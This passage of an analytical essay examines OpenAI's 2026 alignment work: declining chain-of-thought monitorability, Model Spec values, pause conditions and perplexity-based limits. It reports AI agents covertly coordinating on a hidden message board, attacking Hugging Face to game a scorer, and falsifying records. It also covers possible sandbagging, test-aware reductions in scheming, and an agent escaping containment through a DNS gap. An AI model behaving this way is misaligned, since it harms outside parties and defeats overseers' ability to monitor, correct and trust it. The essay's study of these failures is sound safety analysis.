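A developer can reduce the mixing, for example by designing its training more carefully. The other two changes come with greater capability, so even a developer that never supervised the reasoning would probably lose some insight into the model.

OpenAI saw this decline in GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning it found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. It attributed this to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, and OpenAI found no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Because most of these tests instructed Astra to evade the monitors, they show that it can sometimes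 do so but not whether it would try without being told to.

Finding out what the model would do uninstructed is harder. OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to underperform covertly in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion, and if OpenAI is right, it would be hard to confirm or disprove.

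OpenAI responded, according to Transformer, that a model's underlying alignment is the "main lever" for preventing harm and that monitoring is an additional layer of protection. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks. Monitors that catch 95 percent of the cases miss 5, and monitors that catch 60 percent miss 40. To get back to 5 missed cases through better alignment alone, developers would have to make misbehaviour eight times rarer. They would also find it harder to tell whether they had succeeded, because they would be using the weaker monitors to count misbehaviour.

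Pachocki doesn't think the decline has to continue. He hopes researchers can learn how different training objectives affect the reasoning, and can combine reading it with monitoring the model's internal activity directly. But he expects general AI progress to be limited more and more by the level of confidence in monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

One of OpenAI's own tests provides the most striking evidence for Pachocki's argument. In July 2026 the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Faults in ExploitGym made some of the tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One of these agents set up a hidden message board.

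METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company, apparently mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a general way to cheat, but expected the scorer to check how each agent had reached its answer and disqualify any that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check.

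The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified passages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that these passages were small tests that a reader could easily notice, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Fooling a scorer is less sinister than plotting against humans, but an agent that learns to falsify records for the first purpose could use the same skill for the second.

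The incident supports Pachocki's point about generalization because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. A developer who knew only that each agent was trying to pass its own test would not have predicted this.

However, the case is weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Greenblatt put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 percent. Investigators read some 1,300 records that included the agents' full written reasoning, and learned their motives largely from these. Chain-of-thought monitoring was therefore still informative in July 2026, although it had not prevented the attack.

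METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI later said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this either. If so, the cooperation in July was not a sudden accident, and earlier training may have rewarded it.

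### Evidence of progress

OpenAI had tried to train models out of secretive behaviour a year earlier, in a study with Apollo Research. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell sharply:

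| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is good evidence that principles can carry over to new tasks. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. For example, a model might misbehave 5 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, researchers will measure a rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the rate in real use. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement they measured.

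OpenAI's case for Astra rests partly on a test it built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its limits, the fault that caused the attack. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when run without safeguards, and Astra in none.

A model with no failures in testing can still pose considerable risk. If it oversteps its limits 1 percent of the time, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One percent of 20,000 agents would be 200, and in July a single agent set up the message board. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results together with Astra's remaining failures,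 the signs that it recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

These results don't settle how hard alignment is, because optimists and pessimists both expect training to reduce faults that developers can see and measure. They disagree about what a model will do in a situation nobody anticipated, with no sign that anyone is watching. The Hugging Face incident is closer to that situation than any of the tests, and the models did badly in it.

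### What OpenAI wants its models to be aligned to

Even a perfect training method would need a target, which OpenAI sets out in its Model Spec. It published a new version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

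OpenAI organised the new Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling one of them, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach". Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences. Honesty covers what the model knows, what it has done and what it is unsure about. Supporting human agency means helping people understand and choose for themselves, and care means paying attention to everyone the model's work affects.

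The Spec also defines whose intentions take priority. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A model is therefore not supposed to serve humanity according to its own judgment. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It reasoned that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

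In the Spec, OpenAI tries to set a boundary between a model's judgment and its obedience, which can conflict. One passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. Models must also support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report evidence of misalignment.

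Some rules in the Spec would have forbidden what happened in July. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test, and it must not get around restrictions by delegating to others. But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of the Spec to one that users can override.

He also objected that OpenAI had dropped a section telling models to love humanity when it cut back its guidance on style, since loving humanity is not a matter of style. The change seems inconsistent with Pachocki's essay, which had included love for humanity in its description of an aligned AI less than two months earlier. OpenAI could answer that a model acting on its own idea of love might overrule the people it was meant to help. A deferential model is easier to correct, but it does more harm if the people in charge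 give it bad orders or don't understand what they are approving. Deference also has to generalize, since a model that accepts correction in a chat may not accept it in the middle of a month-long project.

OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a Reuters report.

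### Brockman's confidence and Pachocki's critics

Brockman sounded more hopeful than Pachocki in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after Astra's launch. He called Astra "our most aligned model yet" and said OpenAI had "line of sight" on monitorability, meaning it could see a way to keep its models open to monitoring. He believed the company was building its systems so that people could control them. But he also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", and Pachocki expects something similar of monitoring. The two men differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI could see a way to solve the problem without having solved it yet.

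The interviewer thought OpenAI had been careless about security before the Hugging Face incident because it hadn't checked that its closed test environment was actually closed. Brockman replied that the environment did have protections and that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. If the interviewer is right, the incident is weaker evidence of how hard alignment is. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't have made the agents less willing to attempt it. Pachocki also expects agents to become able to break into all but the most secure systems, so developers can't rely on isolation alone.

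虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, rejected Pachocki's starting point. It argued that calling AI "grown" shifts responsibility away from its makers, who choose the data, the training objective and when to stop, and that people can control things they can't fully explain. Both points are fair. Farmers, for example, controlled crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But Pachocki's argument requires only that developers can't reliably predict what their choices will produce. They are still responsible for the results, and the unpredictability gives them more reason to be careful.

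The commentary's stronger objection is to Pachocki's remedy. He wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, although he says that people are losing their ability to monitor such systems. The Chinese critics accepted that scientists have sometimes used tools they didn't understand, but said that he was prescribing the cause of the illness as its cure. He could reply that the automated researcher would start with problems whose solutions people can check, but that would not help with value alignment if nobody can check it well.

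Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to broader AI progress. For instance, RLHF was essential to early assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. If that pattern continues, developers may not be able to finish alignment before building stronger systems. They would have to do some of both at each step, with monitoring good enough for them to know when to wait.

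### Christiano's warning on joining the board

In the weeks after Pachocki's essay, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer there. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

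In his statement, Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well. He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

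One of his two reasons for concern was that AI may soon automate AI research completely, which he thought could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He considered the evidence very uncertain, but thought algorithms might improve more within six months of full automation than in the previous decade. He believed this would result in superintelligence.

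The other is that developers train agents to maximize reward. Such agents might learn to undermine human control, seek power and hide their actions in pursuit of goals that were only correlated with reward in training. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this risk was more than theoretical. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could die.

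Christiano put the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the later two years, since a steady 4 percent a year would total only about 11.5 percent (1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115). He described them as a rough expression of his beliefs, so the exact increase means little. The other 85 percent includes futures in which superintelligence takes longer than three years to arrive or governments and companies slow down in time, so it is not his estimate of the chance that researchers will solve alignment.

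Some AI safety researchers were unhappy with Christiano's decision. One who had also been affiliated with OpenAI said the connection had led researchers, including the two of them, to act with little integrity in the past. Others asked whether Christiano would speak out if the company acted badly. He replied that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which he had not said publicly before, and that he owned no shares in the company. Readers disagreed about whether his new position had softened his language, and some found the statement starker than his earlier writing.

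A more practical objection is that the committee may not control the most dangerous decisions. Its clearest power under OpenAI's agreement with California is to halt a release. Christiano's scenario begins before any release, when a company uses its newest model for its own research. The Hugging Face agents also did their damage when OpenAI had not released anything.

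## When OpenAI says development should slow or stop

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but someone has to decide what would justify a halt. Since 2023, OpenAI has described several conditions under which it, or every leading developer, should slow down. Each condition indirectly shows how hard OpenAI thinks alignment is, because it sets how much evidence of safety is enough. For example, a developer that requires 10,000 tests without a failure before it builds its next model presumably expects dangerous faults to be rarer or more harmful than a developer that requires only 100 does.

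The conditions also differ in what triggers them, who decides, and whether rivals have to agree. A condition that takes effect only if every rival agrees may never slow development.

### A yearly limit on capability growth

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They suggested that governments could set up a joint project for the leading developers, or that the developers could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Once a developer passed a threshold of capability or computing power, this authority could inspect its systems, require audits and restrict their use. Developers of weaker systems would need no licences or audits.

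A speed limit gives researchers more time, but only a fixed amount. If superintelligence is eight doublings of capability away, developers who manage four doublings a year will reach it in two years. A limit of one doubling a year would extend that to eight years, which is long enough if alignment needs five more years of research, but not if it needs fifteen. The three signatories called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question", so they could not know how strict the limit had to be. They did not propose that developers wait until researchers had answered it.

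They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. Because the cost of building it was falling and the number of developers was rising, they thought a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. They concluded that "we have to get it right". This follows if alignment is difficult but achievable, though an unreliable ban might still be the better choice if alignment were out of reach.

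### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted conditions that it could apply without anyone else's agreement. The first version of its Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The company's leaders made these decisions, and its board could reverse them.

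OpenAI revised the Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion and began tracking AI self-improvement, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also kept only two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient for a Critical model.

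A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement when it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI therefore already has a stopping point on the way to recursive self-improvement, and its plan for an automated researcher could bring it to that point. But OpenAI would both write the safety standard and judge whether it had met it.

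The 2025 version also says OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause makes reasonable sense for misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards turn away 95 of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, those 95 people can use it instead, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent very little. Each misaligned system, however, adds its own danger. If a rival's system has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control, and OpenAI releases another with the same independent chance, the risk that at least one escapes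 rises to almost 10 percent (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). Applied honestly, the overall-risk test would therefore stop OpenAI from using the clause here. But OpenAI would be applying the test itself, while losing customers to the rival.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the agents involved and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was pausing work on the model and slowing it down.

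On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was responding by securing its research environments, expanding chain-of-thought monitoring and doing more alignment research. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the slowdown covered the release of models as well as their development. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

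But OpenAI said that researchers moved most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra to other models. For example, if Astra had been using 30 percent of the computing power for developing models, and two-thirds of that went to other models, the total in use would have fallen by only 10 percent. Restricting one model can make that model safer without slowing the company's research much.

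On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, and those OpenAI described covered alignment and monitoring as well as attempts to use the model for attacks.

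OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, about a month after its first warning. The Framework's most serious rating led to a delay of only weeks, either because OpenAI had prepared good safeguards or because it had set itself a low standard. The rating is only indirect evidence about alignment, because a perfectly obedient model could be rated Critical for what its users might ask it to do. But if a model with these skills is misaligned, ordinary computer security may not contain it, so OpenAI needs much better evidence that it is aligned.

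### The September pause and the calls to slow down

Altman was still fairly upbeat at the start of September. He told Axios that "it has all gone quite well so far" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He thought the challenge was getting harder as models became more capable, but that people also had better tools to deal with it.

OpenAI announced another training pause on 25 September, its second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI had linked the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, and that a kill switch had failed.

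A Chinese report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), describes the escape in more detail. During training, an agent was given the task of finding information. It used the search tool it had been given, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but still paused training, testing and any use of tools by its latest models. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual.

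OpenAI also abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment measures. The old run had already penalised this kind of escape, so the agent had done what its training was meant to discourage. This is better evidence about how hard alignment is than a gap in a filter, which an engineer can close.

Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, and suspected that the pause was partly publicity. OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost". On 18 November, less than eight weeks after the pause was announced, overfeed.news listed GPT-6.2 Astra as available to developers. OpenAI could evidently withstand the competitive loss, but that doesn't prove the pause was for show, because it may have trained the model before the pause.

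OpenAI's leaders also wanted other developers to slow down. In September Pachocki said that laboratories might have to do so as research became automated and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Because his condition was that developers would know less about their systems, it could be met before anything had gone wrong. Altman publicly supported a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for somewhat slower development of the most advanced AI. He also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for such systems.

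In October, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that this would take joint action by the leading laboratories and help from governments. Governments could change companies' incentives, make it easier to monitor them and encourage international cooperation. OpenAI promised concrete proposals soon.

### Limits even for an aligned superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

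The second principle extends OpenAI's earlier practice to the whole industry. The first rests on a new premise, quoted by Faisal, that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Suppose a city asks an aligned superintelligence to redesign its electricity grid and receives a plan that its engineers would need thirty years to check. The city can approve the plan without understanding it, or refuse it and lose the benefits. After a hundred such plans, the city's leaders could still refuse one, but they would have no good basis for doing so.

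Even with a perfectly aligned AI, people would keep control only for as long as the AI chose to respect it. If they wanted to stay in control, it could decline to carry out plans that nobody understood, or explain them more simply. But they would be relying on it to decide how much they needed to know, and they could not check whether its explanation had left out something important. They might also be wrong to think it was perfectly aligned.

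Better verification could solve the problem of mistaken trust, but not the problem of plans that nobody can follow. OpenAI seems to have had both problems in mind, because it suggested that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as human abilities grow. Waiting for human abilities to grow would be unnecessary if mistaken trust were the only problem.

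In 2023, OpenAI would have counted it as success to find a reliable way to make superintelligence follow human intent. Under the new premise, a developer that had one would still have to ask how far beyond people the system should go. OpenAI wrote that society must decide this, so machine learning research could not settle it.

The limits could also make the technical problem easier. If people with AI assistants can check work up to a certain level, and no system may go far beyond that level, researchers only have to extend oversight a little at a time. The 2023 plan set no such limit.

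OpenAI also wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this is the strongest condition it has stated, and it applies even if rivals keep building. But in the same post OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it did not say what evidence would show that humanity was about to lose control.

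### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants developers to track their progress with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If the model gave the N tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

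perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average is about 1.386, and exp(1.386) is about 4. As *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explains, this equals the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, which is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

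Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss, which is 1.386 in this example. By Pachocki's figures, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

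OpenAI took these measurements on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster, at 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to begin at 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. This is an argument for tying limits to a measured level instead of a date, since a date that looked cautious in 2025 could already be too late.

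### Whether it can measure danger

Governments and companies could limit either a model's perplexity or the computing power used to train it. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. That progress shows up in perplexity but not in the amount of computing power used.

Perplexity may also be a fairly good guide to how much of a model's reasoning people can't see. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), models with lower perplexity can consistently do more work without writing out their reasoning. This gives OpenAI a reason to tie its first threshold to monitoring, because the improvement that lowers perplexity also makes chain-of-thought monitoring less informative. Changes to a model's architecture can further increase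 hidden reasoning, so developers would also need to measure it directly.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that perplexity does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer that reached the limit could still produce a much more dangerous agent by putting all its effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from that stage.

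Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. The four-token text in the example had a total probability of 1/256. If another model gave the text the same probability but divided it into two tokens, its perplexity would be 16, and with eight tokens it would be 2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but developers would also have to use the same test text. A published text could end up in the models' training data, which would make their scores look better, so an independent body might have to keep the text secret.

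*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 four times, and ranks it as the likeliest each time. Its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 three times but 0.1 the fourth time, when it gives a different token a high probability. Its perplexity is about 1.9, although it is right less often.

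None of these scores measures what a model will try to do. The engineer Andrew O'Shei wrote that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a password that lets software use an online service). In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), he prefers to test whether agents complete tasks, respect the limits of their access and behave safely in isolation. OpenAI proposed using perplexity to decide when developers should stop and demonstrate their safeguards, not as proof of safety, so his objection isn't decisive. Other tests would have to show whether the safeguards worked. Even to decide when to stop, developers would need to combine perplexity with measures of what models can do after all their training.

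Kaplan (2026) took a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but said a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

### No number and no enforcer

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principles, but a fair description of what anyone has to do so far. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Its earlier conditions were more definite about who would decide:

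| Condition | Trigger | Who decides | Must rivals agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 proposal | Yearly growth limit, or a threshold for inspection | Developers jointly, backed by an international authority | Yes |
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | High risk stops release; critical risk stops development | OpenAI's leaders and board | No |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | High needs safeguards before release; Critical also during development | OpenAI | No, but a careless rival can justify weaker safeguards |
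| Pauses of July and September 2026 | Agents escaping from tests or training | OpenAI | No |
| November 2026 proposal | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Not stated | Yes |

OpenAI has thus asked for the most far-reaching limits when others would have to accept them too. A self-interested company would do the same if it wanted to look responsible without giving up much. OpenAI also chose a measure that does not cover reinforcement learning, and a common limit could stop rivals from overtaking it in pretraining.

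However, the limit would restrict whichever company had the best pretraining, which may be OpenAI. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing its scores, which Pachocki acknowledged gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

OpenAI's main reply is that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind. A pause by one company also does little to protect everyone else. If OpenAI is two months ahead of its closest rival and stops for a year, the first dangerous system arrives at most two months later than it otherwise would, and a less careful company may build it.

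This explains why OpenAI wants a shared limit but not why it hasn't named one. For example, it could promise to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 if Anthropic and Google promised the same. If they refused, OpenAI would lose nothing, and everyone would know what it considered dangerous. Kaplan describes a similar, earlier version of the idea from Pachocki, in which each laboratory would individually commit to common limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone.

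Amodei is clearer about enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists what Amodei thinks a law should contain, including risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the law.

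Twelve days before OpenAI's proposal, the policy analyst Anton Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to do it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) nevertheless expects governments to try it soon, perhaps after more incidents in which people lose control of AI systems. He warns that if nobody has worked out a good method by then, policymakers will adopt a flawed one.
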